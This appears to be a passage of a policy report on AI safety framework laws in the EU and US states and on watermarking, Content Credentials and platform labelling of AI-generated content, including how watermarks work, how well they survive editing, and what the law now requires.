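| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publishing a framework, reporting critical incidents within 72 hours | Most of the framework's content |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Most of the framework's content |

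Signing the European code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show this another way. Signers must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and not go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. They still define "unacceptable" themselves, though a regulator can now ask them to explain the definition.

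California's law does more to make a company's own safety framework binding. A large developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it breaks the law, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework appeared to require for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Enforcing a company's framework gives its lawyers a reason to make the text vaguer, as the Canadian chemical companies' lawyers understood in 1979.

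SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework. It requires a developer that makes an important change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, and published its reasons the same day. Anthropic meets its legal duties through separate compliance documents, so breaching the policy would not automatically break the law.

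New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes' income at Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or about eleven days' income. In the race model, only the European fine comes near what a developer might gain from releasing a model a few weeks early. A proven violation would also embarrass a company that markets itself as careful, which may worry it more than the fine.

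Illinois's audits could matter more than any of the fines, because a company can't remove a legally required audit by revising its own policy. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the state's law, signed in July 2026, as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large developers. But if an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, a company that promised little will easily pass.

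## Do watermarks and Content Credentials serve the public?

The White House commitments of 2023 included helping people recognise AI-made sound and images. Promises to mark AI-generated content look easier to enforce than safety frameworks, because anyone with the right detector can test a file for the mark. But a mark helps the public only if it reaches the viewer. Several companies handle a picture on the way, and each has its own reasons to keep, remove or ignore the mark.

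### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several equally good choices for its next word. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the weather was cold and either "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice. A watermarking program replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. A simplified version has four steps:

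1. The model narrows the next word down to two equally good candidates.
2. The program combines the key, the previous four words and each candidate, and turns each combination into a number between 0 and 1. The numbers look random, but the same combination always gives the same number.
3. The model writes the candidate with the higher number.
4. Later, a detector that has the key recalculates the number for each word in a text and takes the average.

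Each candidate still wins half the time, so readers notice nothing. The numbers average about 0.5 in ordinary text and about 0.67 in watermarked text, because the higher of two random numbers averages two thirds. A short text can average far from 0.5 by chance, so the detector works better on long ones. The table gives approximate results for this simplified version when the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary texts.

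| Free word choices in the text | Detected as written | Detected after someone replaces a quarter of the words |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75% | 5% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 17% |
| 400 | Over 99% | 66% |

Editing weakens the watermark so much because each number depends on five words in a row. If someone replaces a quarter of the words at random, the chance that all five remain unchanged is 0.75⁵, or 24 percent, so about three quarters of the signal disappears.

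OpenAI's tests of its text watermark show the same pattern. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found about 80 percent of passages of roughly 150 words and 95 percent of passages twice as long. The 17 percent in the title matches the table by coincidence, because the table's numbers are invented. Detection was also much worse for mathematics, where the model has fewer free choices, and computer code has the same problem.

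Adding the watermark has little downside for the developer. Google DeepMind, which developed the method that Anthropic uses, served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic says the effect on speed is negligible.

### Marks in pictures and signed records

An image watermark encodes a message in many pixel changes, each too small to see, and a detector reads the message back. PixelSeal, a scheme from Meta, hides 256 bits. In an unmarked picture, about half the bits match the expected message by chance, so a match of 58 percent or more is good evidence of a mark. The watermark can spread the message across the whole picture, which helps it survive damage to any one part. Google's SynthID, a family of watermarks for different media, also marks the pixels of images, and OpenAI has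 added it to its images since May 2026.

Content Credentials work more like a signed delivery note:

1. The camera or program writes down where the file came from, for example that an AI model generated it.
2. It calculates a short code from the file's contents, which would change if anyone altered a single pixel.
3. It signs the record and the code with a private key. A certificate links that key to a known company.
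4. A program that edits the file adds its own signed record, so the history grows with each edit.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the code and checks the signatures. If someone has altered the picture or the record since the last signature, the check fails.

The record is metadata, which accompanies the picture but isn't part of it, and anyone can delete it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that uploading, resizing or taking a screenshot can also destroy it. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot but carries much less information, so OpenAI uses both.

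### What a mark can prove

| Result of the check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | A particular developer's model probably handled the content | Whether the model wrote it, translated it or only edited it |
| Valid Content Credentials | The signer vouched for this record, and nobody has changed the file since | Whether the record is true |
| Neither | Nothing definite | Whether AI made the content |

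A signature is only as reliable as the device that makes it. In September 2025 Nikon revoked certificates for its Z6III camera after a user found that its multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken. Even a camera that works perfectly can sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen.

A missing mark doesn't show whether a picture is AI-generated. The picture may be a real photograph, it may come from a generator that adds no marks, or a website may have deleted its metadata. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore gives no verdict when it finds neither a watermark nor Content Credentials.

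### Which marks survive ordinary edits?

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested four watermarks on five outputs each. They checked every output as generated and again after two separate changes typical of ordinary users.

| Medium and watermark | Changes tested | Originals detected | Changed versions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (SynthID-Text) | Paraphrase, summary | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
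| Audio (AudioSeal) | Different speed, added noise | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Images (PixelSeal) | Compression, added noise | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Video (VideoSeal) | Different speed, added noise | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

The detectors found 9 of the 10 text and audio originals but only 1 of the 20 changed versions. They found all 10 image and video originals and 19 of the 20 changed versions.

Twenty outputs are far too few for precise rates, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The test was also harder on text than on pictures, because paraphrasing and summarising by another AI model can replace nearly every word, while compression leaves a picture looking much the same. Even the unedited texts barely passed the detector's threshold, and longer ones might have done better. Commercial image generators don't publish their detection scores, so Nemecek and colleagues used openly available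 schemes, which may differ from those in commercial products.

Watermarks are more likely to survive careless handling than a deliberate attack. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites a method, MarkNull, that can strip watermarks from AI-generated images. So a platform can probably use watermarks to identify AI-generated pictures from ordinary users, but it can't rely on them to catch a determined forger.

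### Who gains from marking?

Makers of cameras and editing software can sell proof of authenticity as a feature. A news agency that has to defend its photographs against accusations of fakery has a reason to prefer a camera that signs them. Sony, Nikon and the Associated Press all belong to the industry group behind Content Credentials, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. Commercial interest is probably most reliable here because the buyer benefits directly, as with Energy Star.

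AI developers have a weaker private reason to use watermarks. A model's quality can fall if it trains on too much AI-generated material, a problem known as model collapse, and watermarks help a developer keep its own output out of its training data. But a developer can often recognise its own text without a watermark by logging what its model wrote. Logging is one of five methods in the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026). A watermark is more useful to other developers, but only if they can use the detector.

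Marking AI output also gives a company a reputation for good faith. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a company can earn this reputation just by announcing a watermark, without giving outsiders a way to test it, a risk they call symbolic compliance. The public benefits only when somebody can read the watermark.

Platforms have the least to gain. They must process every upload, decide how to interpret unclear signals and handle complaints from people whose photographs they mislabel. A label may also make a popular post less popular. Viewers get most of the benefit but don't pay the platforms for it.

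### OpenAI's text watermark

A developer that watermarks text might even lose customers. By August 2024, OpenAI had kept a working text watermark unreleased for about two years. Willison (2024) quotes The Wall Street Journal's account of two surveys that OpenAI commissioned or ran in April 2023. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But 69 percent of ChatGPT users thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

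The fear of false accusations was reasonable. Suppose a school checks 1,000 short essays, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them. At the detection rates that OpenAI later published, the detector would flag about 80 of those 100 and wrongly flag nine of the other 900. If the students who used ChatGPT had each changed a quarter of the words, the detector would flag 17 of their essays and still wrongly flag nine others, so about a third of the accused students would be innocent.

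The 30 percent figure points to a textbook collective-action problem. It measures what users said they might do, not how many left, but a company that believed them had good reason to wait until its rivals added watermarks too. The EU's AI Act has now forced companies to act. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text for users in the EU. Elsewhere it added no watermark by default, although business customers that build on its models could switch one on. Only approved researchers and expert organisations could use the detector. OpenAI said that starting in one region would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback."

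This is how a company would behave if the law were its main reason for marking text. But OpenAI's technical worries are real. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". A public detector would also help cheats, who could keep editing a text until the detector no longer flagged it.

Other developers made different choices. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark text worldwide, because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) describes how this upset many people, even though Google had apparently been doing something similar with Gemini. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) dates Google's use of the same method to 2024 and says that it attracted far less attention.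 Users may therefore object more to hearing about a watermark than to the watermark itself, which would give developers a reason to mark text without announcing it and to say little about how to detect the mark.

In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) makes the fairer complaint that Claude's watermark can flag text the model only proofread. Anthropic replied a day later, in effect, that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's own words for the watermark to register reliably. But a heavily edited human essay could still carry the watermark, and the detector can't distinguish it from an essay that Claude wrote.

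### How many image generators add marks?

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. They asked each for a neutral picture of a PhD student and for an obvious fake, usually Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they searched the files for metadata, watermarks and other marks, and read each provider's documentation.

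Nineteen of the 50 generators (38 percent) added some machine-readable mark. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models added marks, compared with only 11 of the other 40. Many of those 40 were small apps built on somebody else's model, and the original developer's watermark often did not carry over. The most common mark was metadata, which is easy to remove.

Visible labels were rarer. Nine generators (18 percent) put one on the picture, but five of them let users remove it, three for a fee. The other four (8 percent) always labelled their pictures. A company that charges to remove a label evidently thinks customers don't want it. OpenAI adds a visible mark to an image only if the user asks for one (its help pages suggest a wording).

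The survey predates the EU's marking rules by more than a year, so it measures what companies did voluntarily, though some may have been preparing for the law. The share has probably risen since. The survey also gives each generator equal weight, even though the big developers that mark their images produce far more of them than a little-known app does. Still, a forger needs only one generator that adds no marks.

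### What platforms do with the marks

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms. None kept the credentials, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, platforms that had all promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool.

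Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Technology explains only some of these failures. In the second test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. But Meta marked its AI images with a different kind of metadata, and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some of the images that Instagram recognised. Meta sits on the steering committee of the group that promotes Content Credentials, so it could presumably have used them.

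Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the marks but sometimes use the information only internally. A platform may want to know which posts came from AI, for instance to rank them, but not want to tell its users.

That calculation may be changing as users tire of low-quality AI content. Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, reports that seven companies, including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok, have taken steps to label, limit or demote posts made entirely by AI. The article relies on an executive at Billo, which sells videos by human creators and so has an interest in the trend. But even a real crackdown gives creators a good reason to strip the marks, because they lose viewers when a platform detects AI. Instagram's newer rule is better designed because it penalizes hiding the use of AI. According to MediaPost's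 *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* (2026), it restricts profiles that feature AI-generated people without disclosing it.

In December 2026, Instagram also put more of the responsibility for labelling on creators (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Advertisers' behaviour suggests that this won't achieve much without checks. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, flagged 3,379 advertising files on Facebook and Instagram as containing AI-generated media, and only two of them disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). It flagged one in 11 of the files it examined. If the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary files, about a tenth of the 3,379 would be mistakes, but the disclosure rate would still be close to zero.

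### What labels do to viewers

Labeling some fakes can make people trust the unlabeled ones more. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed news headlines to 5,271 people. Compared with a control group, people who saw warnings on some of the false headlines believed those headlines slightly less, but believed the false headlines without warnings more. A second experiment found the same effect on what people were willing to share.

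Viewers are partly right to trust unlabelled pictures more. Suppose 200 of 1,000 realistic pictures in a feed come from AI. If the platform labels 67 percent of the AI pictures, 66 of the remaining 866 pictures are fakes, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is fake falls from 20 to about 8 percent. But viewers will also put more trust in those 66 fakes, including the ones that somebody made with an unmarked tool in order to deceive. At Instagram's labelling rate of 14 percent, the chance would fall only to about 18 percent, so viewers who took a missing label as reassurance would be badly misled.

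In the second experiment, the implied truth effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. Viewers could then see that an unmarked headline had not been checked. If pictures work the same way, signed photographs from real cameras could be as useful as labels on fakes. However, these experiments tested warnings about false news, whereas an AI label doesn't tell people whether something is true.

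People treat an AI label as a warning. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found in experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate, even if it was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. An honest publisher that labels accurate AI-assisted work therefore makes readers less likely to believe it, which gives the publisher a reason not to label.

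Labels seem less effective against persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments for various policies and told some of them that an AI had written the text. Nearly all of those who were told believed it, but the arguments persuaded them about as much as they persuaded the other participants. A label that people notice and believe therefore won't necessarily protect them from being persuaded, though they may still want to know that a message came from AI.

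### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark their output so that machines can detect it as AI-generated. Organisations that use these systems must tell people when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These duties began on 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*), but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The Act's fines of up to 3 percent of turnover apply to these duties. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything.

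A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The European Commission assessed it as adequate on 8 July 2026, according to *Watermarking* (2026), and about 190 organisations have signed it. By default, signers must offer the public free detectors, but Verfassungsblog (2026) explains that they may restrict access to detectors for free-form text. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so by asking people to apply for access. On the day of the December deadline, Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early text watermark and worked on OpenAI's, said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

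The EU's rules also leave companies to assess their own marks. Article 50 requires robust marks "as far as this is technically feasible" but sets no minimum detection rate. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that the article requires neither a shared test nor an independent audit. A developer could therefore comply by using a text watermark that a quick paraphrase removes, and nobody outside the company could measure how often that happens.

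California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, as CEPA notes. Large providers must embed a hidden record of origin, offer a free detection tool and give users the option of a visible label. An amendment in October 2025 moved the starting date to 2 August 2026, to match the EU's. From January 2027, it also requires large platforms to show users the origin data attached to a file and bars them from knowingly stripping it. From 2028, camera makers must offer buyers the option of signed records.

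China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go furthest, requiring both hidden and visible marks on text, images, audio and video. The accompanying national standard specifies, for example, the size of a label and how long it must stay on screen, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Platforms must check uploads for hidden marks and tell viewers what they find. Finding out whether they do so reliably would require a test like Indicator's.

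### Which links does self-interest supply?

| Link in the chain | Does self-interest supply it? | Where the law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras sign real photographs | Yes, where buyers will pay for proof | California, as an option, from 2028 |
| Large developers mark images | Mostly | EU, California, China |
| Small apps mark images | Seldom | EU, China |
| Developers mark text | Google did; OpenAI waited for the law | EU, China |
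| The public can check images | Partly, and usually one developer at a time | California; the EU's code |
| The public can check text | No | Nowhere reliably |
| Platforms keep and display marks | Unreliably | China; California from January 2027 |

The judgement about platforms is the firmest because two sets of tests support it and the obstacle is clearly not technical. Three platforms labelled every OpenAI file in March 2026. They could do the same for other developers' files if those developers used a common format and the platforms were willing to read it. California's duty on platforms is therefore likely to do more for viewers of images than another improvement in watermarks. In Europe, Article 50 places no duty on a platform that only hosts someone else's picture, although the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to manage such risks more generally.

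The law has led developers to mark AI-generated text, but the public can't read the marks. Giving everyone access to the detectors would lead to more false accusations against writers and help cheats avoid detection, so restricting access may be the right choice for now. If access is restricted, an independent laboratory should at least test the detectors and publish their error rates, as laboratories now do for products with the Energy Star label.

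None of these measures constrains people who run an open-weight model on their own computer. They can delete the few lines of code that add the watermark, and they are the users most likely to have a reason to do so.
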